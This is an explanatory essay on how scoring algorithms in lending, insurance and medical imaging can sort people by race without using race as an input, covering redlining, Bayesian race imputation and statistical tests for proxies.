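# Proxies for Race in Algorithms: Why Scores Are Read as Race Whatever Their Designers Intended

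## What a proxy for race is, and why models leave race out

Lenders, employers, police forces and courts use algorithms to score people, for example on how likely a borrower is to repay a loan or a defendant is to commit another crime. In the United States, most of these systems do not take race as an input. Many still sort people much as a racial category would, and the people affected, journalists and some judges often read them that way. A race-like measure is a score, indicator or category that is not recorded as race but divides people along similar lines, or appears to observers to do so.

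The usual explanation is that the algorithm uses proxies, which are variables that stand in for others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adopts the loosest definition, under which anything that correlates with a protected attribute is a proxy for it. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. This definition is enough to start with, but it is very broad. In *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, the legal scholar Fanna Gamal (2026) observes that nearly every input to an algorithm correlates with race in some way, and that neither statisticians nor courts agree on what makes a correlated variable a proxy.

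### How a scoring model works

Developers build a scoring model from records of past cases, which for a lender are old loans. Each record contains features, which are facts about the borrower such as income, length of employment or address. It also contains the target, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. In a process called training, a machine-learning program searches the records for patterns that link the features to the target. This produces a model, in effect a formula that uses a new applicant's features to calculate a score estimating the chance of default. The lender then picks a cut-off and refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above it.

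The choice of target is one of the least visible choices people make in building a model. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, imagines a company that wants to pick out good employees and defines them as those who rarely arrive late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will score badly on this target even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

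The past cases used to train a model matter just as much. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications and trained on admission files from earlier years. The program put women and people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, apparently because the staff who chose students in those years had done the same. A model trained on past decisions reproduces the judgement of the people who made them. A model trained on past outcomes, such as defaults, doesn't copy anyone's judgement, but its predictions still reflect the circumstances that made some people default more often than others.

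### Recorded race and perceived race

To find out whether a model sorts people by race, an analyst has to know each person's race, which can mean recorded race or perceived race. Recorded race is the category that appears in a dataset. Sometimes the person chose it, which makes it self-identified race, and sometimes an official filled it in. Perceived race is the race an observer takes a person to have. A landlord who meets a prospective tenant at the door acts on perceived race, without seeing any record. What exactly the landlord perceives is a matter of debate, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) discuss at length in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*.

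These can differ for the same person, and officials can also disagree among themselves. Gamal describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who had served in the United States military. At the time, federal law allowed only white people and people of African birth or descent to naturalise. In 1920 an Oregon court ruled that Thind qualified. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court held that he was not white. Nothing about Thind had changed except his official classification. The judges had asked about his caste, his "blood" and his birthplace, so they were themselves using proxies to decide his race.

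Lending data often does not include race. Analysts then use imputed race, an estimate of the probability that a person belongs to a racial group, based on data such as surname and address. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper from the lending company Upstart, notes that such estimates add uncertainty to any measured gap between groups and can bias it.

### Fairness through blindness

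American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as a lender would if it gave every white applicant ten extra points. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects that its purpose does not justify. (In Europe the corresponding terms are direct and indirect discrimination.) The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required high school diplomas and test scores. As Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, the Court held that the Civil Rights Act forbade such requirements if they disproportionately excluded racial minorities without sufficient justification. How far disparate impact still counts outside employment is disputed, and the federal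 regulator rewrote its rule on this for credit in 2026.

Developers leave race out of models mainly because of the ban on disparate treatment. *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for examiners, states that a lender generally may not consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction and, with some exceptions, may not even ask about it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed credit rules. Its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended in July 2026, permits a sound statistical scoring system to use age, within limits, but no other protected attribute.

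A separate federal regulation generally requires the mortgage lenders it covers to collect and report applicants' race, so a mortgage lender may well have this information on file and still have to keep it out of the decision. Other lenders mostly do not have it.

Under the Constitution, courts also apply their strictest scrutiny when a public body intentionally classifies people by race. Gamal reports that programmers almost always exclude the race variable for fear of breaking antidiscrimination law. Researchers call this approach "fairness through blindness" or "fairness through unawareness". It assumes that a model cannot discriminate by race if race is not among its inputs.

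Leaving race out has some merit. If race is not a feature, two applicants who differ only in race must get the same score, and an examiner can confirm this by reading the list of inputs. No one has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large. The CFPB takes a similar view in its commentary. It says credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively and so avoid problems of disparate treatment, which it considers more likely when an employee also uses discretion in the decision.

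Leaving race out of a model is a weak safeguard because people who differ in race usually differ in other recorded respects too. Names give information about a person's background, and so do combinations of facts that each reveal little, such as the websites someone visits. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* calls the removal of protected attributes ineffective for this reason. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) largely agrees, though it accepts that removing them reduces explicit bias. Sharma adds that a model that uses ZIP codes, surnames or occupations may carry the same information as race itself, so a critic could argue that it amounts to disparate treatment, which leaving race out is supposed to prevent.

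According to Sharma, lenders typically drop a feature once they have identified it as a proxy, which makes the model predict less well. It is hard to know where to stop removing features. Gamal describes developers who take out ZIP codes and other geographic indicators but keep variables that correlate with race about as strongly, often without explaining the difference.

### Why postcodes are the standard example

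Geography comes first because of redlining, the refusal to lend in neighbourhoods on the basis of who lives there, which was official practice in the United States for decades. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, redlined from its first year, 1934. According to Federal Reserve History, its staff had concluded that no loan could be economically sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, and its 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the FHA had worked out its own method before another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew colour-coded risk maps of 239 cities in the same decade. Popular accounts often blame those maps, but the paper found that they had little effect on where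 either agency did business. Congress banned racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. A present-day model can still reject loans in the same neighbourhoods, even if nobody involved chose locations with race in mind as FHA staff did.

### A lender with two districts

A made-up lender shows how this can happen. It has 1,000 applicants from two districts.

| | Black | White | Total |
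|---|---|---|---|
| East | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| West | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Both | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The lender's file contains each applicant's district, income and payment history, but not race. A model trained on old loans rates the East district as risky, and the lender refuses everyone who lives there. It turns away 300 of its 360 Black applicants, or 83%, and 100 of its 640 white ones, or 16%.

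Four questions about this refusal are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether race can be worked out from the file, whether the model relies on that information, whether observers read the result as racial, and whether anyone intended it.

Race is fairly easy to infer from this file. Someone who guesses "Black" for every applicant from East and "white" for every applicant from West will be right about 840 of the 1,000 applicants. Without the district, the best guess is "white" for everyone, which is right for 640. Sharma, borrowing a term from Weerts and colleagues, calls the degree to which a feature allows this kind of inference its proxy capacity. It is a fact about the applicants and where they live, and it holds before the lender trains any model.

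Whether a model relies on a proxy depends on how the model makes its decisions. Suppose the lender ignored the district and refused applicants who had missed two payments in the past year, and suppose 10% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants had done so. It would refuse 36 Black applicants and 64 white ones. The district would still be in the file and would still predict race as well as before, but the lender would not use it to make decisions.

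In the original case the model uses the district, but it is harder to say whether it uses the district as information about race. Perhaps a factory in East closed and its workers, Black and white alike, fell behind on their loans. The district would then predict default even if everyone in both places were of the same race. Or perhaps East residents default more often because their families have less wealth to fall back on, for reasons that go back to segregation. Banks and colleagues have the second sort of case in mind when they describe a lender whose model excludes race but predicts default from the shops, banks and census tracts that people use or live in. They say these variables predict default partly because of what they reveal about race. The refusal rates could be the same in both cases. Many people would call the district a proxy for race in the second case but hesitate to do so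 in the first, and competing definitions of a proxy classify such cases differently.

A refused applicant sees only their own letter. Someone who can compare all the letters with the applicants' race sees that the lender refused 83% of Black applicants and 16% of white applicants, and may well conclude that it is turning away Black people. The lender can reply that it refused 100 white applicants from East on the same terms and accepted all 60 Black applicants from West. Both descriptions are accurate. The lender may not have noticed the gap, because its file does not record race.

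Real companies have been in this position. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Princeton Review, which charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring in the United States, depending on the customer's area. Journalists found that people in heavily Asian areas were 1.8 times as likely to be charged the higher prices, whatever their income. He also cites COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending without using race or skin colour. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants, which its maker disputed. In both cases the reporters judged the system by its effects on different groups, so showing that race was not an input would not have answered their criticism.

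The 83% and 16% would be the same whether the lender singled out East to avoid Black customers or just accepted what the training produced, so the lender's intent can't be inferred from them. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks Princeton Review probably had no racial aim and may just have found that people in some areas would pay more. He also warns that an organisation can choose a proxy on purpose, which is harder for outsiders to detect than open discrimination. In an intermediate case, a lender might produce the pattern by accident, learn of it from a newspaper and keep using the model because it is profitable.

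A lender might also look at race to narrow the gap, by training several models, comparing their refusal rates for Black and white applicants and using the one with the smallest difference. Banks and colleagues point out that a model can produce unequal results, including through proxies, without any human decision-maker considering race. A lender that compares refusal rates in this way does consider race. Banks and colleagues argue that this practice is at risk because the Supreme Court increasingly insists on colour-blindness, treating a benign racial purpose no more leniently than a hostile one.

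## How a model recovers race from data that omit it

Deleting the race column may not remove race from the data, because the remaining columns can hold the same information. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. A model can use ordinary probability to infer race from those columns, as the example of the lender with two districts shows.

### From a district to a probability

Before we know an applicant's address, our best estimate of the chance that the applicant is Black is 36%, the share of all applicants who are Black. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance something is true by the chance it is false. The starting odds here are 36 to 64, or 0.5625.

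The evidence is that the applicant lives in East, as 83.3% of Black applicants and 15.6% of white applicants do. Living in East is therefore 5.33 times as likely for a Black applicant as for a white one. This ratio is the Bayes factor of the evidence, and the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = Bayes factor × old odds

The new odds are 5.33 × 0.5625 = 3, which means a 75% probability that the applicant is Black. Counting applicants gives the same result, since 300 of the 400 from East are Black. An address in West has a Bayes factor of about 0.2 and lowers the probability from 36% to 10%.

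The probability that an applicant is Black, given their address, also depends on the share of applicants who are Black. If that share were only 5% and each group still lived in East at the same rate, the Bayes factor would remain 5.33, but an address in East would raise the probability from 5% to only 22%.

### How weak features add up

Suppose the lender deletes the district and keeps three weaker features: whether the applicant has a prepaid phone, whether they use a certain credit union and whether they went to one of a handful of colleges. Their Bayes factors are 2, 2 and 3. For an applicant with all three, the odds grow like this:

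| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of being Black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 36% |
| Prepaid phone (factor 2) | 1.13 | 53% |
| Credit union (factor 2) | 2.25 | 69% |
| College (factor 3) | 6.75 | 87% |

A reviewer who checked these features one by one might approve all of them, yet together they reveal more about this applicant's race than the district did. Race is harder to infer for applicants with only one or two of the three features, so the gain in accuracy varies across applicants.

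Multiplying the factors is correct only if the features are independent within each racial group. Among Black applicants, and separately among white applicants, people with prepaid phones must be just as likely to use the credit union as people without them. If the people with prepaid phones are exactly the people who use the credit union, the second feature adds no information, so its factor is 1 and the final probability is 77% instead of 87%. The general rule is to calculate each new factor only among people who share the features already counted.

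Dependence between features can also make them more revealing. If half of each group rents and half of each group owns a car, neither fact alone predicts race. But if nearly all Black renters own cars and nearly all white renters do not, the two facts together identify race in nearly every case. Sharma, following Weerts and colleagues, uses "simple proxy" for a single feature that reveals race and "complex proxy" for a set of features that reveal it jointly.

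A program that trains a credit model fits it to predict default, not race, and doesn't do this arithmetic. But if default rates differ by race in the old loans, a combination of features that predicts race will usually also predict default to some degree, and the program may give it weight. Logistic regression, a common type of scoring model, adds one weight per feature. This is equivalent to multiplying factors, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. More flexible models can also pick up combinations like the renters with cars.

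### Estimating race from surname and address

Analysts do the same thing deliberately when they impute race. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health disparities. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, taken from census surname tables. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Dividing by the sum over all groups r′ makes the probabilities add up to one.

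With two groups, this is the same odds rule. If a surname's bearers are 20% Black and 80% white, the odds that a bearer is Black are 0.25. For an applicant from East, the factor of 5.33 raises the odds to 1.33, a probability of 57%. For someone with the same surname in West, the probability is 5%. A later version, BIFSG, also uses the first name.

Xin and colleagues trace the method's use in a series of car-loan cases that began in 2013, when the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million over discriminatory pricing. Republican staff of a House committee attacked the method as "junk science". The CFPB published a paper on it in 2014. *The Fair Lending Model* (Emily Black, Miranda Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, found that the CFPB paper gave many companies a tacit way to test for discrimination without asking customers their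 race. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered similar testing.

Many of these companies keep data on race away from the people who build the models. At one institution in *The Fair Lending Model*, modellers could test draft models with a tool that reported bias without showing anyone's race. The institution limited the number of runs because the results of enough tests could reveal information about race, making the tool "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

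### Where the estimates go wrong

North Carolina's voters state their race when they register, so their records can be used to check a model's predictions. Xin and colleagues used BIFSG to assign 1.85 million of these voters to their most probable group. Their counts imply that the method was right for 91% of white voters, 79% of Hispanic voters, 65% of Black voters and 57% of Asian voters. It put nearly a third of Black voters in the white group.

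BISG makes errors partly because it treats surname and address as independent within each racial group. Relatives often share a surname and live near one another, so this assumption is not quite true. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, note that within subpopulations the errors consistently go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in a large sample. To correct this, they use voter files to learn which surnames occur where.

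BIFSG can also misclassify a woman as her husband's race when she takes his surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured this error in six states with more than 38 million registered voters. BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. To check that surnames were responsible, Dasanaike looked at North Carolina women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using their earlier surnames raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for the Hispanic women in this group and from 13.5% to 40.1% for the Asian women. It did not improve accuracy for women whose partner was of their own race.

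Mistakes about individuals' race often distort the group averages a fair-lending analyst needs, because the mistakes are related to the outcome under study. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, conclude that this generally makes disparities look smaller than they are. Their correction, BIRDiE, assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race with the same address and other observed characteristics. Dasanaike found that this assumption fails for women who share the surname of a partner of another race, because they also differ politically from other women of their own race. In that case, BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gap between Asian men and women in party preference.

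Published margins of error are also usually too narrow. According to *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024), standard confidence intervals account for limited sample size but not for uncertainty in the race estimates.

### What imputed race does to an audit

Regulators and companies often test for discrimination with a regression, a calculation that estimates how much prices differ between groups, with or without adjusting for other factors. In March 2026 Xin and colleagues showed what happens to the answer when imputed race replaces the real thing. They gave each North Carolina voter in 100 ZIP codes the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same ZIP code, age group and gender. Then they estimated how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month:

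| Group | Self-reported race | Misclassification alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

In the middle column, everyone is assigned the average premium of their true group and then sorted by imputed race. For Black voters this shrinks the gap by about a third. Of the people BIFSG placed in the Black group, 22% were white, and their lower premiums pulled the group's average down to $2.08 above the true white average. The Black voters it placed in the white group helped to raise that group's average by $0.37, which leaves a gap of $1.71. Xin and colleagues prove that misclassification always shrinks differences if equal numbers are misplaced in each direction. The numbers here are only roughly equal, since the method placed 140,072 Black voters in the white group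 and 82,036 white voters in the Black group.

With actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black voters is $3.42, which is 29% too large, because BIFSG's errors depend on where people live. BIFSG tends to assign residents of heavily Black ZIP codes to the Black group, and premiums are also related to a ZIP code's racial make-up. The imputed Black group therefore contains too many people from places with high premiums, and this outweighs the shrinkage. After adjustment for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74.

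The design probably exaggerates the effect of geography because premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and gender. Even so, an auditor who sees only the last column could not tell that its figures overstate the gap for Black drivers and understate it for Hispanic drivers.

### A test for single features

A lender also has to decide which features reveal too much about race. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, some lenders sort variables into coloured lists. Red variables may not go into models, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. These lenders have no agreed way to decide which list a variable belongs on, and in November 2026 Sharma proposed one. Upstart, the lender that employs Sharma, paid for the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

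The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as individual districts or tenths of the income range. It then finds the share of people in each region who belong to the group in question and takes the highest share. If that reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy:

max P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T

Z = 1 means that a person belongs to the group, and X is the feature. Sharma uses the maximum because an average can hide a small region of the feature where the group's share is high. In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but about 78% of the people in one region of the feature. The feature's overall correlation with group membership was only 0.02, so a screen based on correlation would have missed this region, but a flexible model could have exploited it. The drawback of using the maximum is that a small region can have a high share by chance, so Sharma advises using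 confidence intervals to allow for this.

The obvious threshold would be a fixed share, such as 95%. But a fixed share demands very different evidence for groups of different sizes. If a group makes up half the population, a region reaches 95% when its Bayes factor is 19. If the group makes up 3%, the factor has to be about 614. For a group of 80%, 4.75 is enough. A feature could therefore be hundreds of times as common in a small minority as in everyone else and still pass. Sharma instead fixes the Bayes factor B and works out the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

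T(B, π) = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

With B set at 19, the threshold is 37% for a group that makes up 3% of the population, 95% for one that makes up half, and 98.7% for one that makes up 80%.

Whether the lender's district passes depends on the choice of B. Black applicants are 36% of the total, so B = 19 gives a threshold of 91% and B = 3 gives one of 63%. East is 75% Black, so the district passes with B = 19 and fails with B = 3. Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation and suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

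Using imputed race makes the test less sensitive. If an estimator gives every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region that is 95% members will appear to be 86% members. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but this only works if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. BISG uses the address, so its errors are related to ZIP code. A lender that relies on BISG therefore can't apply the corrected test to ZIP code, the feature critics mention most often.

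Sharma would adjust a feature that fails rather than delete it. A second model calculates a correction for each applicant from their other features and adds it to the original value. This model is trained to lower the highest regional share while keeping the corrections as small as possible. The program needs data on group membership during training, but not when it scores new applicants.

Sharma tried this on 2018 California census data, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Education failed the test at B = 3, because people in the category "some other race" were 12% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version brought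 the highest share down to 16% and avoided about three-quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion.

That saving is modest and comes from public data that include no loans. The method also handles only simple proxies. The adjuster even relies on the other features jointly revealing group membership, and those features stay in the model. Sharma responds that lenders should also test for disparate impact. The law is also unsettled on whether developers may use race this way, even if only during training.

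### Race in X-rays

Models can also recover race from medical images, though it is harder to see why than with a postcode or a surname. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally thought impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and it stayed high when they tested chest X-ray models on data from other hospitals.

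The researchers then looked for what allowed the models to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Models still recognised race in images that had been filtered until radiologists could not tell they were X-rays, and they did better than chance on images of four by four pixels. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. The researchers never isolated a feature that explained the results, and concluded that it might be impossible to remove race from such images.

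Later work found that how hospitals take the images is part of the explanation. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite research showing that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam through the body, contribute a good deal. In their own experiment, they trained models to diagnose disease, then tested how well race could be predicted from the models' internal representations, the numbers a network computes from an image before it produces an answer. The AUC was 0.64, far lower than for models trained to find race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on data from a second hospital, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference at the first.

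### Whether diagnosis depends on it

A diagnostic model might use race as a shortcut and miss disease in some patients. The strongest evidence for this comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who studied CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists on a test set of 666 images, but its rate of missed disease differed much more between Black and white patients than theirs did. In a larger dataset from Boston, it also wrongly cleared Black patients more often than white ones. Race could be predicted from the model's internal representations with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists asked to identify race from the same images did little better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that this encoding of race could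 explain the missed diagnoses.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that link on 230,697 images from the same Boston hospital. They took the internal representations of six models, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, and retrained the final step that makes the diagnosis. If the diagnosis relied on that part, accuracy should have fallen. Race could be predicted from the representations with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUC twelve times as much. For CheXzero, removing race lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.0013.

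The models still performed differently across racial groups. The gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served group averaged 0.069 across nine models. Kim and colleagues tried removing race in six of them, and the gap barely changed. Some of that gap is probably noise, since the best and worst of four groups will always differ a little. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 0.060 across 117 models at the Boston hospital, while chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046. None of the gaps at that hospital or a second one was statistically significant.

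The rate of false alarms did differ. Each model in that study used one cut-off for all patients. Among images without the condition being detected, the median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates was 12 per 100 images in Boston and 6 per 100 at the other hospital. So a model can rank patients about equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores overall. Lotfinia and colleagues saw the same pattern with networks trained on racially balanced data and with one that had no training before they fitted its final classifier. They do not claim to know the cause.

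After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal for race, a more flexible program could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. A diagnostic model with a more complex final step might use that remaining signal. Their experiment therefore can't rule out that some models use race, but it shows that a high AUC for predicting race is poor evidence that they do.

The same caution applies to the lender. An analyst can calculate Bayes factors and BISG probabilities, and run Sharma's test, without looking at any lending decisions. To find out whether the lender's model uses the information about race that these methods reveal, the analyst has to test the model itself.

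## Statistical tests for a proxy

An analyst may know that the lender's district reveals race. It is harder to tell whether the district predicts default because it reveals race or for some other reason. Answering that requires data on default as well as race, and statistical definitions of a proxy differ on what to look for in those data.

### Two explanations for the same refusals

Suppose that in case A, 10% of Black borrowers and 5% of white borrowers default, wherever they live. In case B, 9% of borrowers in East and 5% in West default, whatever their race.

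| Default rate | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers, East | 10% | 9% |
| White borrowers, East | 5% | 9% |
| Black borrowers, West | 10% | 5% |
| White borrowers, West | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone in East | 8.75% | 9% |
| Everyone in West | 5.5% | 5% |

The last two rows show the predictions of a model that uses only the district. In case A, East looks riskier by 3.25 points, but only because more of its residents are Black. The gap disappears when we compare borrowers of the same race. In case B, East looks riskier by 4 points, and the gap is the same among Black borrowers and among white borrowers.

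If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 7%, it turns away all of East and accepts all of West in both cases, so we can't tell from the refusals alone which case we are in.

### Correlation with race

The loosest definition counts any variable correlated with race as a proxy. The correlation between living in East and being Black is 0.66 in both cases, so the district is a proxy by this definition in both.

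*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a counterexample to this definition. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race and predicts who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. But it predicts the disease by detecting the variant that causes it, so calling the test a proxy for race would be odd, however strong the correlation.

Correlations also depend on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool sold worldwide but most popular in Atlanta. One of its features might correlate strongly with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. Correlations can also change with what other information the model has. The language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant once we know which country they live in. An auditor who tries enough populations and combinations of features can label almost any feature a proxy, which Tschantz calls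 "proxy fishing".

A stricter rule, which Tschantz attributes to Kraemer and colleagues, counts a feature as a proxy for race only if race correlates with the target more strongly than the feature does. Under this rule, the sickle-cell test is not a proxy. The rule also distinguishes the lender's two cases. In case A, default has a correlation of 0.095 with race and 0.063 with the district, so the district is a proxy. In case B, the correlations are 0.052 and 0.079, so it is not. However, the rule doesn't measure how much of the district's predictive power comes from race.

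### Prediction that depends on race

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, by the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), defines a proxy by the reason it is useful. *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince 2020) reduces the definition to two conditions. A neutral feature must disproportionately harm a protected group, and its power to predict the target must come from its correlation with the protected attribute. In one of Prince's examples, a car insurer finds that people who shop at a men's clothing store make different claims from other customers. If that is only because most of the shoppers are men, shopping there is a proxy for gender.

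In the best-known example from Prince and Schwarcz, the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic information, but its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic predisposition to cancer. Membership helps the model predict claims because members are more likely to make one, but joining the group doesn't cause cancer. If the insurer could add applicants' genetic predispositions to the model, membership would probably stop helping it predict claims. Membership is therefore a proxy for the genetic information.

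By the same reasoning, the lender's district is a proxy in case A but not in case B. Nobody at the lender has to intend this, since a model can learn to use the district through ordinary training. Prince and Schwarcz call this unintentional proxy discrimination.

### The omitted-variable formula

Economists have long had a formula for how a regression changes when someone leaves out a variable. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply it to race. For the lender, let East equal 1 for people who live there and 0 for everyone else, and let Black work the same way. The full relationship is

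default = b₀ + b₁ × East + b₂ × Black + error

Here b₁ is the gap between the districts among people of the same race, and b₂ is the gap between the races within a district. Race is itself related to the district:

Black = a₀ + a₁ × East + remainder

The number a₁ is the difference between the districts' Black shares. East is 75% Black and West is 10% Black, so a₁ is 0.65. If we substitute the second equation into the first, we get

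default = (b₀ + b₂a₀) + (b₁ + b₂a₁) × East + (error + b₂ × remainder)

Neither the error nor the remainder correlates with East, so a regression without race gives East a weight of b₁ + b₂a₁. The extra term, b₂a₁, is the omitted-variable bias, which Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effect of race.

In case A the district has no effect of its own and the racial gap is 5 points, so the weight is 0 + 0.65 × 5 = 3.25, and all of it is proxy effect. In case B the district's own effect is 4 and the racial gap within each district is zero, so the weight is 4 + 0.65 × 0 = 4, and none of it is proxy effect.

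The proxy effect is zero if either b₂ or a₁ is zero. A feature can therefore have a high proxy capacity, as the district does in both cases, without any proxy effect. The formula is arithmetical, so it holds whether or not living in East causes anyone to default.

### The two-regression test

An auditor can test for this by fitting the model without race, then with race, and comparing the weight on each feature. The weight on East falls from 3.25 to 0 in case A but stays at 4 in case B. Tschantz traces the idea back at least to a report by the Federal Trade Commission. Huang and Hooker (2026) write in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the tests insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have specified apply this criterion, though neither regulator names it.

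The test needs accurate data on race. If the auditor's records were wrong for a random tenth of each racial group, the weight on East in case A would fall only to 1.7 points, because a race variable with errors can't account for the whole effect. The auditor would conclude that about half of the district's weight has nothing to do with race, when all of it does. Errors of this kind are common in imputed race, and they add to the distortion in group averages that Xin and colleagues measured.

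Another difficulty is that some training methods split weight between features that carry the same information. Tschantz describes two features that predict the target equally well. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives either feature a weight of 1 when it is used alone, but gives each 0.5 when both are used. Since each feature's weight falls when the other is added, the test would classify each as a proxy for the other.

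The result also depends on which outcome the auditor uses. Some audits compare regressions of the algorithm's scores or prices instead of defaults. They would miss case A, because the lender's score depends only on the district. Adding race to a regression of the score leaves the weight on East at 3.25.

Huang and Hooker found a further problem with audits of prices. To decide whether a shift in a weight is more than chance, auditors calculate its margin of error from its variance:

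Var(w₁ − w₂) = Var(w₁) + Var(w₂) − 2 Cov(w₁, w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights without and with race. Standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and drops the last term. But both regressions use the same prices, so the two weights tend to rise and fall together, and dropping the term exaggerates the variance and hides real shifts. The usual formulas for the first two terms are also wrong, because they assume that prices contain random noise, whereas most pricing algorithms always quote the same price for the same customer. These corrections can reverse an audit's result. On quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the standard method flagged none, while the corrected one found a statistically significant shift at all 34.

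Even a perfect version of the test would show only that the district in case A predicts default because of race, not why Black borrowers default more often. The reason might be family wealth, which the lender hasn't recorded. If the auditor could add wealth to the regression, the weight on race might vanish too.

### Unintentional redlining

The legal scholar Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that Prince and Schwarcz's rule is too narrow, an objection Hellman first made in 2023. Hellman imagines a bank whose algorithm has no data on race but uses ZIP codes to predict repayment, and so excludes Black and Latino borrowers disproportionately. ZIP codes also reflect wealth and income, which predict repayment, so they would still be useful if the bank controlled for race. By Hellman's reading of the rule, they are therefore not a proxy for race, although many people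 consider this a typical case of one.

Case B is the extreme version of this. The lender refuses the same applicants as in case A, but its district passes.

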